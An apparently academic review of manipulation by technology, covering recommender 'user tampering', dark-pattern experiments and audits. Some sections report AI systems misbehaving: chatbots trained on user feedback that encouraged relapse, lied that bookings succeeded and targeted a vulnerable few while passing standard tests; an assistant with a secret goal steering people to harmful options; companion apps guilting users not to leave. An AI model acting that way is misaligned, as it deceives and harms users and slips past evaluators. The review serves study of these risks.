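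Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks what it takes to *be* manipulated. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would have ended up with the same false belief in the same way, so Klenk thinks the manipulator's capacities don't matter. On this view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". Without that qualification, a woman who takes a night job because somebody stole her savings would wrongly count as manipulated, since an injustice explains her behaviour too.

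### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition for AI systems. They discuss four things a definition might require.

- **Incentive:** the behaviour would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
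- **Harm:** on one definition, people would have been better off if the system hadn't acted.

One of their examples is a recommender that gets people to start a long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it feel they should finish. The system has an incentive to do this if it is rewarded for viewing time. To test for intent, researchers could simulate viewers who don't mind abandoning a series, retrain the system on them, and see whether it stops recommending long ones. The influence is covert if viewers don't know why the series appeared, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

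An incentive to manipulate is an unreliable test, because a system may never learn to act on it, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by luck. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out counts harmful actions as manipulation even if a system tries them only once while exploring. A definition that leaves out harm would also count software that chooses maths exercises, because it has an incentive to change what students believe, though it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

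Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This can't be quite right, because it would count a child's open nagging for ice cream as coercion.

### How a system gets an incentive to change its user

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed *causal influence diagrams* to show what a system could gain by influencing. In this simplified diagram of a recommender, an arrow means that one thing affects another:

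```
today's recommendation ---> today's click ---------------> reward
          |
          +---> user's tastes ---> tomorrow's click -----> reward
```

The recommender can earn reward along the top row by working out what the user already likes, or along the bottom row by changing what the user likes. If some change in taste would make tomorrow's clicks more likely, the system has an incentive to bring it about. This incentive arises whenever recommendations affect tastes and the reward includes tomorrow's clicks, even if nobody put it there deliberately.

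*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains why the diagram has to include tastes that the software never observes. Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The software has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

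*User tampering* is a term for a recommender changing people's opinions to earn more reward later. Tampering is "learnable" if the system would gain by it. A system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect opinions. The second definition is useful because, at least in a simulation, researchers can check it by comparing two training runs, without having to decide what the software intends.

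### Simulated users who changed their tastes

Around 2020, companies including Facebook were starting to use reinforcement learning, which trains software to maximise reward over a series of actions. They pursued long-term results partly to reduce clickbait. But software trained this way also has more opportunity to change people in ways that increase its later reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The software made thirty recommendations in a row to one user, each a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. Users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own side, an effect loosely based on social media research.

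In the simulation, a strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If those chances stayed the same, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing eight right-wing articles first raises the chance of a left-wing click to 75%, the highest the simulation allows (this speed of polarisation is invented for the example). On average, those eight articles get 0.8 clicks and the next 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Software that maximised only the chance of the next click would never start with the right-wing articles.

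The trained software did something very similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, the next quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles the user now liked even more. It didn't do this to the centrist, whose opinions it couldn't usefully change. A crude strategy of recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful source did about as well, but the software still learned to polarise people each time the researchers retrained it.

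Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender harmed simulated users by changing their tastes. The users behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, so the recommender could raise engagement by moving them towards those tastes. The researchers scored the content users chose by the tastes they ended up with, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

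| Recommender trained for | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement looks best when judged by users' current tastes and worst by the other two standards. Short-sighted training reduced the problem. The penalty largely removed it, but engagement fell by about 30%. Random recommendations are a debatable baseline, because people's tastes might get worse even without a recommender's influence.

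Both simulations show that training alone can produce steering that nobody asked for, but they can't tell us how often this happens on real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive. Auditors of live platforms can't observe users' tastes directly.

### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

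The same question soon came up for chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and tested it in four settings.

In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool for buying tickets had failed. Other users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions that revealed their own views.

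Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told people that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of choices people were considering, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

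Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. Suppose 20 users in every 1,000 are vulnerable and the chatbot gives 16 of them dangerous advice. Then only 1.6% of conversations go wrong, so a general test could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did not make it much less harmful in the therapy setting. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

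Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by having a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. This is a little like how Joan presumably sees her gifts as generous. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent.

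The largest limitation is that all the users were played by other language models, whose instructions made some of them reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot higher. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, only that a small minority may be enough to produce it. It is hard to believe that fewer than one in fifty people ever approve of advice that is bad for them.

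### Judging a system by where its users end up

The situational account suits these systems because it depends on whether the system gains from users choosing worse, not on whether software has intentions. The formula applies to each person separately, so 98 people who got good advice don't make up for two who didn't.

Software doesn't gain anything in the ordinary sense, so "gain" has to mean either the company's profit or the reward that shaped the software in training. These can differ. A booking assistant that lies to a customer gets a thumbs-up today, but may lose the company that customer when they discover the lie at the airport. Reward is the better reading because it explains why the assistant lies.

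In the therapy setting, the chatbot receives its reward when the user approves of the reply, whether or not the user then takes the drug. So the reward depends on the user approving of bad advice, which is a less serious bad choice than taking the drug. The account can still call this manipulation, since a user who judged the advice properly would have given it a thumbs-down. In the setting where users asked for advice about trying something harmful, the reward depended more directly on the harmful choice, because users gave higher ratings after doing what they had asked about.

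A formula that ignores intent can count accidents as manipulation. Suppose a railway ticket machine has a badly designed screen. Out of every 10,000 passengers, 1,000 buy a ticket that costs £5 more than the one they need, so the railway earns an extra £5,000. Nobody planned this or has noticed it. Those passengers choose worse than they would with a clear screen, and the extra money depends on their mistakes. By the formula, the railway is manipulating them, but most people would say the machine is just badly designed.

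The condition about gain excludes many accidents. If the confusing screen made people buy tickets to the wrong station at the same price, the railway would gain nothing from their mistakes. The stranger who looks like Daniel's ex gains nothing from Daniel's drinking either. But the condition can't exclude profitable accidents.

A defender of the account could add Pepp and co-authors' condition, so that steering counts as manipulation only if it exists partly because of the bad choices it produces. The ticket machine then wouldn't be manipulating anyone, since its screen would look the same if every passenger bought the right ticket. The chatbot would be manipulating its users, since its harmful advice remained after training only because some users approved of it.

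Companies could often check whether software is exploiting customers' mistakes by retraining it. Suppose software chooses when to send a betting bonus and earns a point for each acceptance. It gets 5 points per 100 offers at noon and 40 at 2 a.m., so it learns to send them at 2 a.m. The company could retrain it with points only for acceptances that customers still stand by a week later. If it then earned about 5 points per 100 offers at either hour, sending them at night would no longer earn it more, and the company would know that it had learned to choose 2 a.m. because customers made more mistakes then.

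Under this condition, whether the ticket machine is manipulative can also change over time. If a manager discovers the extra £5,000 and cancels the new screen to keep the money coming in, the bad design stays in place partly because it makes passengers choose worse. The manager didn't create the confusion and may never describe it as manipulation, but is at least reckless in Baron's sense.

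## What dark pattern experiments show about the mechanism

Whether the railway's confusing ticket screen is a dark pattern depends on whose definition we use. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from researchers, regulators and lawmakers. Eight require the designer to intend the effect, and ten don't mention benefit to the company or harm to the user. Some don't fit their own examples. One group of researchers defined dark patterns as deceptive but included nagging among their examples, though an app that asks every morning for permission to send notifications isn't deceiving anyone.

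Mathur and colleagues describe designs by six attributes. Four of these change the "decision space", meaning the choices in front of the user. Asymmetric designs make some choices harder than others, restrictive designs remove choices, covert designs hide how they influence users, and designs with disparate treatment put one group of users at a disadvantage. The other two affect the information users receive. Deceptive designs give users false beliefs, and information-hiding designs conceal or delay facts that users need.

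The decision space includes both the options people have and how easily they notice them. A company that provides no online cancel button has changed its customers' options, but one that makes the button pale grey has left the options alone and is counting on customers to overlook it. The attributes also don't show whether a design does any harm. Nudges are supposed to help, yet Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, sort 87 nudging techniques into similar categories, such as changing what people read about their options and changing how the options are arranged.

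### Sorting the common designs

We can use Mathur and colleagues' descriptions to try to work out whether each design misleads people, changes their options or makes them choose worse, although the researchers don't ask this.

| Design | Does it mislead? | Does it change the options? | Could someone who knows the facts still choose worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False countdown timer | Yes | No | Yes, if the clock flusters them |
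| Hidden costs | Yes, until the last page | A little, since starting again elsewhere takes time | Yes, if they pay because of the effort they have already spent |
| Hard cancellation | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if they keep putting it off |
| Nagging | No | A little, since each refusal takes effort | Yes, if one of many prompts catches them |
| Shaming | No | Barely | Yes, if they feel guilty for no good reason |
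| Autoplay | No | A little, since stopping now takes an action | Yes, if they had meant to stop |

Most of these designs can work by changing people's options or by leading them to choose badly. Suppose someone has a subscription they no longer use. It costs £8 a month, and cancelling it requires a phone call they would pay £15 to avoid. If the contract has one month left, they are better off paying the £8, and the company has only changed their options. If it has a year left, they should make the call, because staying would cost £96. But each month they may compare the call with a single month's fee, decide to wait, and end up paying the whole £96. The company then profits because they chose badly, even though they knew all the facts.

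Nagging can work even if people never get worse at refusing, because the app needs only one "yes". Suppose a user doesn't want to share their contacts with an app, but taps "yes" one time in twenty out of carelessness or irritation. After 20 prompts, the chance that they have shared their contacts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The dark pattern closest to the 2 a.m. betting offer is "last minute consent", which is on a list by the French data protection agency, CNIL. Mathur and colleagues describe it as asking for consent to collect data just when people are in a weak position because they are hurrying to finish something. The request can be completely honest and easy to refuse, so at least one regulator already counts a purely situational tactic as a dark pattern.

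### Signing up for identity protection

The best-known experiments are in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021). The researchers falsely told nearly 2,000 American adults that they now had a subscription to an identity theft protection service. Anyone who didn't decline it would get six months free and then pay a monthly fee. To make the bill believable, the researchers claimed to have worked out each person's postal address.

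One group could accept or decline on a neutral screen. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the button for accepting, and had to click through "other options" to decline. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns and also had to go through several screens of information and answer a confusingly worded question before they could decline. Acceptance rates were 11.3% in the neutral group, 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group.

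Because the researchers assigned people at random, the three groups presumably wanted the service about equally. So at least 31 in every 100 people would have accepted on the aggressive screens but declined on the neutral one. Accepting and declining can't both be good choices for these people unless the aggressive screens made refusing more trouble. The screens did so to some extent, and someone who wanted to finish the survey could reasonably have taken the six free months and planned to cancel later.

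People with less education were more susceptible to the mild designs. Only the aggressive designs angered people, which suggests that a company that cares about its reputation would do best to use the mild ones.

The price result is the closest these experiments come to measuring decision quality. The monthly fee was either $2.99 or $8.99 in the first experiment, and either $8.99 or $38.99 in the second. When the researchers used dark patterns, the price did not affect how many people signed up. If people were weighing the service against its cost, fewer should have signed up at the higher price.

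In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act now didn't work.

The trickery account and changes to the options explain the strongest effects, because hidden information and trick questions mislead people, and obstruction mainly makes refusing harder. The "act now" messages failed, which is a problem for anyone who uses the false countdown timer as a standard example of manipulation. Shoppers may have seen too many such messages. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021) cites an observation that travel websites have used scarcity messages so heavily that people now ignore them on other sites too. The "act now" messages also advertised identity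 protection, which few people were afraid of missing, and a countdown timer on a half-price mattress might work better.

### What happens at the payment page

In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the price result means much. Participants in the earlier experiments never had to enter a card number, so they may not have believed that accepting would cost them anything.

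Zac and colleagues built a website for an invented investment product, BeanStocks, and recruited 2,500 people in Britain to review its design. After the review, participants who clicked "Tell me more" saw an offer to invest at least £10. The neutral version had a green button for proceeding to payment and a red one for rejecting the offer. Another version had the same text but a light grey reject button. Other versions shamed people for refusing or made refusing harder. Anyone who accepted went straight to what looked like an ordinary payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The researchers then told them that the product didn't exist.

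The dark patterns got more people to accept, and they worked about equally well across incomes and education levels, and to some degree across ages. This conflicts with Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding about education, possibly because Zac and colleagues analysed only people who had asked to hear more about an investment, who may have been more alike than the general public. If the result holds, it fits Helberger and colleagues' claim that everyone is vulnerable in digital markets better than the idea that manipulators mostly find weak people.

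The dark patterns had less effect once people reached the payment page. One explanation is that people had another chance to think there, so those who had clicked carelessly could correct the mistake. But accepting also became harder at that point, since people had to find a card and spend real money. Either way, experiments that count only the first click probably overstate how much people would buy. The same result suggests that dark patterns are most dangerous on sites that already hold a customer's card details, as betting apps usually do, because the first click can complete the purchase.

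### Counting mistakes instead of sales

None of this shows that anyone who accepted was worse off. A few participants may have wanted identity protection or an investment account. Most dark pattern experiments have this limitation, because they measure how many people accept rather than how well they choose. *Dark patterns in online shopping*, for example, reports two experiments with imaginary purchases in which several dark patterns made people buy more impulsively, but an impulsive purchase can still be a good one.

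In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues asked 7,430 people in six European countries what monthly discount they would want for letting an entertainment service share their data. Participants then chose between two packages. The cheaper one shared their data, but its discount was always €2.50 smaller than the one they had asked for. Someone who had wanted €4 off would be offered €1.50, so by their own answer they should have refused it. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would earn €5 for choosing consistently with their earlier answer and 50 cents otherwise.

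One group saw a neutral screen. For a second group, the researchers hid the data-sharing behind three dots that people had to click. A third group saw a message urging them not to waste time looking for something to watch and promising suggestions they would love. The researchers point out that the message truthfully described the offer as personalised. A fourth group saw the same message with a picture matched to their personality, such as friends watching television together for extroverts.

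The researchers also varied how much people hurried. Half the participants earned money for explaining their choice and took 144 seconds on average. The other half lost money for every second they spent and took an average of 24 seconds. The table shows how many chose the package that contradicted what they had said they wanted.

| | Time to think | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral screen | 38% | 45% |
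| Added by hiding the data-sharing | 12.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Added by the message | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Added by the message and picture | 9.8 points | 5.5 points |

This is the best evidence so far that a design can make people choose worse by their own standard. Each mistake cost €4.50, so people lost an average of 55 cents when the data-sharing was hidden and 27 cents with the message alone. The message had about half the effect of hiding the facts, even though it contained no obvious falsehood and left both packages available. The effect is clear when the picture is added to the message, but the researchers used one-sided tests, and the effect of the message alone would narrowly miss significance in a stricter two-sided test.

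Being in a hurry raised mistakes by about 7 points even on the neutral screen, roughly as much as the message did. Together with the failure of the "act now" messages, this suggests that hurrying makes people choose worse, but that urgent messages often don't make them hurry. However, the comparison group had to explain their choices, which probably made them more careful than ordinary shoppers. The hurried group could also earn up to 75 cents by being quick, an incentive ordinary shoppers don't have, so some of them may have sensibly chosen speed over care.

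Dark patterns increased mistakes less among participants who were in a hurry. When the data-sharing was hidden, about half of the participants made the mistake whether they hurried or not. Perhaps hurry and hidden information mislead largely the same people, those who won't look closely. If so, a company that already hides its fees would gain little by adding a countdown clock.

The 38% mistake rate on the neutral screen is suspiciously high. The researchers added other features to make the packages look realistic and showed one price by the year and the other by the quarter, so even this group had to do some arithmetic. People also stated their preferences by answering a hypothetical question, which some of them may have got wrong.

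The researchers therefore ran a laboratory experiment with lotteries, in which participants had a financial reason to state their preferences truthfully. An emotional message again made choices less consistent. Participants made fewer mistakes over the rounds, but they learned less when the message was present. Merely highlighting one option had no reliable effect, so a bright green button alone may be less dangerous than critics suppose.

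### Designs that people notice

If manipulation works only because people are unaware of it, as Strudler thought, dark patterns should stop working once someone points them out. Bogliacino and colleagues tested this in two ways. Some participants had to confirm their choice after seeing a summary of it. Others, in the group shown the personalised picture, also read that the company had used their data to prepare the offer. Neither measure clearly helped. Among people with time to think, the confirmation step reduced mistakes by 0.3 to 2.5 points, depending on the design, and adding the disclosure reduced them by only 0.1. Among hurried people, the disclosure version reduced mistakes by 3.5 points, but this may have been chance.

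This is only weak evidence against the hidden-influence account, because the disclosure revealed the personalisation, which had not clearly added to the message's effect anyway. A better test would have corrected the mistake itself by telling people, "You asked for €4 and this package gives you €1.50." If people still took the package after reading that, they would be choosing against a preference they had just seen in writing, which neither ignorance nor a false belief could easily explain.

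Other evidence also suggests that noticing a dark pattern is not enough to resist it. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* treats spotting a dark pattern and resisting it as separate abilities, and reports that both depend partly on the design. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens made people angry and still got the most sign-ups, though the people who were angry may not have been the ones who signed up. Obstruction hardly needs to be secret, since it can hold up people who know what is happening, such as someone who has spent twenty minutes trying to cancel a gym membership.

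### Autoplay and playlists

There is less experimental evidence about autoplay. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, asked 120 American users which things in the YouTube app made them feel most and least in control of their time. Users said autoplay reduced their control in 87% of the 32 answers that mentioned it, and they said the same of recommendations in 77% of 128 answers. Several people described going down a "rabbit hole", or watching just one more video until hours had passed.

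By contrast, in all 39 answers about playlists, respondents said that playlists increased control, although YouTube also plays the videos in a playlist one after another without asking. This is hard to explain if the problem with autoplay is that it bypasses a decision, because a playlist bypasses the same decision. But users chose the playlist's videos earlier, and a playlist ends. A defender of the situational account can argue that a playlist plays what people planned to watch, while autoplay extends the session beyond that.

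Irrelevant recommendations always made people feel less in control, but answers about relevant ones were divided almost equally. Some people liked recommendations that matched their tastes, while others found the match too close. In later design sessions with 13 users, people wanted more control when they had come to do something specific, such as follow a recipe, and less when they just wanted to relax. So autoplay may make someone choose worse when they have a task to do but suit the same person well when they are relaxing. But Lukoff and colleagues measured only how much control people felt they had, not whether they chose badly.

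### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can extend a session by appealing to the user's emotions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 replies from six popular apps to users who were saying goodbye. Five of the apps used emotional tactics, in more than a third of cases. The companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or describe itself grabbing them by the arm.

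In experiments with American adults, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who received an ordinary farewell. The ratio is so large partly because most people send almost nothing after an ordinary farewell. The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

Saying goodbye is unusually good evidence that someone wants to leave. If they then stay for another ten minutes without enjoying it, they have probably chosen worse by their own standard, and the app has gained from it. But people in a paid study lose very little by sending a few extra messages, so they may not have minded.

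The trickery account can explain the curiosity if the companion had nothing interesting to add. It explains the anger less well, because someone who stays to tell a chatbot off for being clingy understands the situation quite well. The same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app. This reaction resembles the anger at Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens, and is another sign that influence can work without being hidden.

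### An assistant working for someone else

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a less visible kind of influence. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was too expensive, and one with a low price but endless subscription fees.

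Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed. It was instructed to help some participants, while for others it had a secret goal of promoting one of the harmful options. Some of the assistants with this secret goal also had a list of psychological tactics.

The assistant with a secret goal moved people towards a harmful option in about 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. The helpful assistant did so in 13% of the emotional cases. The paper is inconsistent about the helpful assistant's figure for the financial cases, giving both 28% and 36%, but the gap is large either way. People were also less likely to improve their choices after talking to the assistant with a secret goal. In the financial cases, 5% of them switched to the best option, compared with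 32% of those who talked to the helpful assistant.

Giving the assistant the list of tactics barely changed how many people moved towards a harmful option. When it had the list, few of its financial replies used the sort of trick usually listed as a dark pattern. Researchers classified 3.9% of them as fabricating information and 3.0% as creating urgency. The assistant relied much more on pleasant feelings, diverting attention and justifying the bad option.

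But the trickery account explains these results well. Every participant with a manipulative assistant had reason to think it was on their side, and it wasn't. Between 76% and 87% of them rated it as helpful. A salesperson on commission may use the same charm and diversions, but customers know who pays the salesperson. Sabour and colleagues didn't test whether people would have resisted an assistant that admitted its goal. In the financial cases, people noticed signs of a hidden motive more than twice as often when the assistant had the list of tactics (29% against 13%), but about as many moved towards a harmful option as when it didn't have the list. This is only a hint that noticing a hidden motive doesn't help people resist, because the people who noticed may have been the ones who resisted.

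This experiment does measure decision quality, but by the researchers' standard. For the purchases, they based that standard on an imaginary customer's budget and needs, which is reasonable. For the emotional problems, they based it on research into which ways of coping tend to be healthy, but someone who prefers to complain to a friend before doing anything constructive may not be making a mistake. None of the decisions had real consequences for the participants.

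### How much each account explains

The trickery account explains the largest effects. Hidden information and trick questions were among the most successful designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. In Bogliacino and colleagues' work, hiding the data-sharing did about twice as much damage as the message. Trickery probably also explains the effect of the assistant with a secret goal. Obstruction and hard cancellation instead work largely by making it harder to refuse.

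The situational account also covers cases that depend on trickery, but it doesn't predict which designs will make people choose worse. Its own contribution is to cover the effects that remain when people have the facts and their options stay the same. In the European experiment, these effects were about 6 to 10 points for emotional messages and 7 for hurry. They are real, but much smaller than the 35 points in the worked example of the 2 a.m. offer. The companion apps may provide another example, if people who stay because they are angry later wish they had left.

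The hidden-influence account does worst, since people often give in to designs they can plainly see. Evidence on this, and on decision quality in general, is still thin. Only the European experiment compared choices with what participants had said they wanted, and none of the researchers followed up weeks later to ask whether participants regretted their choices. For now, the best way to predict which of two screens would sell more unwanted subscriptions is to check what each screen hides and count the clicks it takes to refuse.

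## What recommender audits can and cannot show

Counting clicks works for a subscription page because everyone sees much the same page. A recommender system gives each user a different feed and changes it as they watch, so researchers have to audit it to find out what it does. They use test accounts, donated viewing histories, and experiments on real users' feeds. Platforms also run their own experiments.

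Suppose someone means to stop watching at eleven. The feed keeps them there until one, when they are too tired to decide much, and they watch for another hour and regret it. To show that the feed manipulated them on the situational account, an audit would need evidence that the feed made them tired or acted when they were already tired, that they chose worse by their own standard than they would have with a different feed, and that the system's objective, such as watch time, rewarded the extra hour.

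### Test accounts

In the simplest kind of audit, software runs a test account by fixed rules and records what the platform recommends. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a careful version. Each account first watches 25 videos on one topic, which is enough for TikTok to build a profile, and then sits idle for a day. For the next 15 days, it scrolls the main feed for an hour a day. A program predicts which videos a user with those interests would watch, and the account skips the rest after a second or two.

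Test accounts are a good way to find out what a recommender responds to, because the auditor controls everything they do. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) describes a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than 100 test accounts and found that watch time plays a central role in what TikTok recommends. It also describes an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown harmful videos sooner and more often than the accounts of older users. That is a good reason to worry about what children see, but it doesn't show that anyone chose badly, because a test account can't stay up too late or regret what it watched.

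The results may not last either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. It also warned that test accounts often behave in ways no real user would.

Even if an account that follows every recommendation ends up watching extreme videos, a person with the same interests might have found those videos anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by having bots copy real people's viewing histories. They picked 125 histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, 93 of them from a group that mostly watched far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next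 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one picked the top recommendation each time, one picked a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one picked a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each far-right video in the first half of a history widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale where 0.08 is one standard deviation, so 20 such videos would widen it by at least half a standard deviation. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

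Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects what they prefer, and that popular stories about manipulative algorithms are overstated. Their findings are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube steers people towards extreme politics, at least on desktop computers and since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But the researchers count whatever the real person watched as that person's preference, even though recommendations may have led them to some of it. If years of recommendations had changed someone's tastes, as in the simulations of preference shifts, this method would count the changed tastes as the person's own. Measuring partisanship also doesn't show whether people regret what they watched, since someone could stand by every political video and still wish they hadn't spent three hours on chess clips.

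### Donated histories

TikTok users can download their viewing history, and some give it to researchers. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 users with questions adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction, which asks about problems such as relapse and conflict rather than hours of use. They classed 27% as "highly likely addicted", based either on their answers to these questions or on their agreeing that they were addicted. Then 107 participants donated their histories, which covered 4.2 million video views.

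| | Highly likely addicted | Less likely addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per day | 87 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average session | 8.6 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Average gap between sessions | 4 to 5 hours | 9 hours |
| Share of time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. | 56% | 49% |

Heavier users had sessions of similar length to other users' but mostly came back more often, which weakens the case that the main problem with the feed is that people can't stop. Yang and colleagues counted a gap of about three minutes as the end of a session, so a person who paused to answer a message might have started a new one. But the average session was short for everybody. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt scrolling, intervenes after 15 minutes, partly because earlier research found that negative feelings about phone use often emerge after 10 to 20. The typical TikTok session ends before those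 feelings would be expected, although some sessions are very long.

The figures for night use might mean that the feed reaches people when they are tired, or equally that people who sleep badly pick up their phones. We can't tell which from donated histories, because nobody assigned the users to different feeds. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), earlier studies of TikTok hadn't linked changes in a user over time to what the platform recommended to them.

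Viewing records are also a poor way to identify people who are unhappy with their use of a platform. When Yang and colleagues trained software to identify users who were highly likely to be addicted from their viewing patterns, it missed more than half of them. A platform would have more data, but it would probably still have to ask people whether they are unhappy with their use.

### Asking people about their own feeds

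*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 806 American users of Twitter (now X), recruited in February 2023. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

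Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Compared with the latest tweets, the ranked ones expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier, though slightly happier.

People said they liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than unranked ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. They may have stayed because the tweets were a bit better or because they were angry, and we can't tell which from the averages.

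The ranked tweets left participants angrier, which is some evidence that a feed can change people's emotional state. But the participants were rating tweets, so the audit can't show whether angry people went on to make worse choices. It also measured their reactions only in the moment. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram, led by Andrew Guess, that measured the ranking algorithms' effect on political hostility over up to three months and found no significant change.

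The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People's considered preferences may therefore lead them into an echo chamber. On the situational account, that isn't manipulation, because they are getting what they want by their own standard, but it could still be bad for everyone else.

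### What software learns from people in a hurry

A feed might exploit choices people make in a hurry, even if it didn't cause the hurry. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 Americans to choose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested different races and genders. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Hurried people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the stranger's name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried people.

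The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first moved recommendations from a person's own group up by 2.7 places, and the second by about 1. A feed trained on hurried choices might therefore show people what they tend to click on in a hurry, even when they have time to choose carefully.

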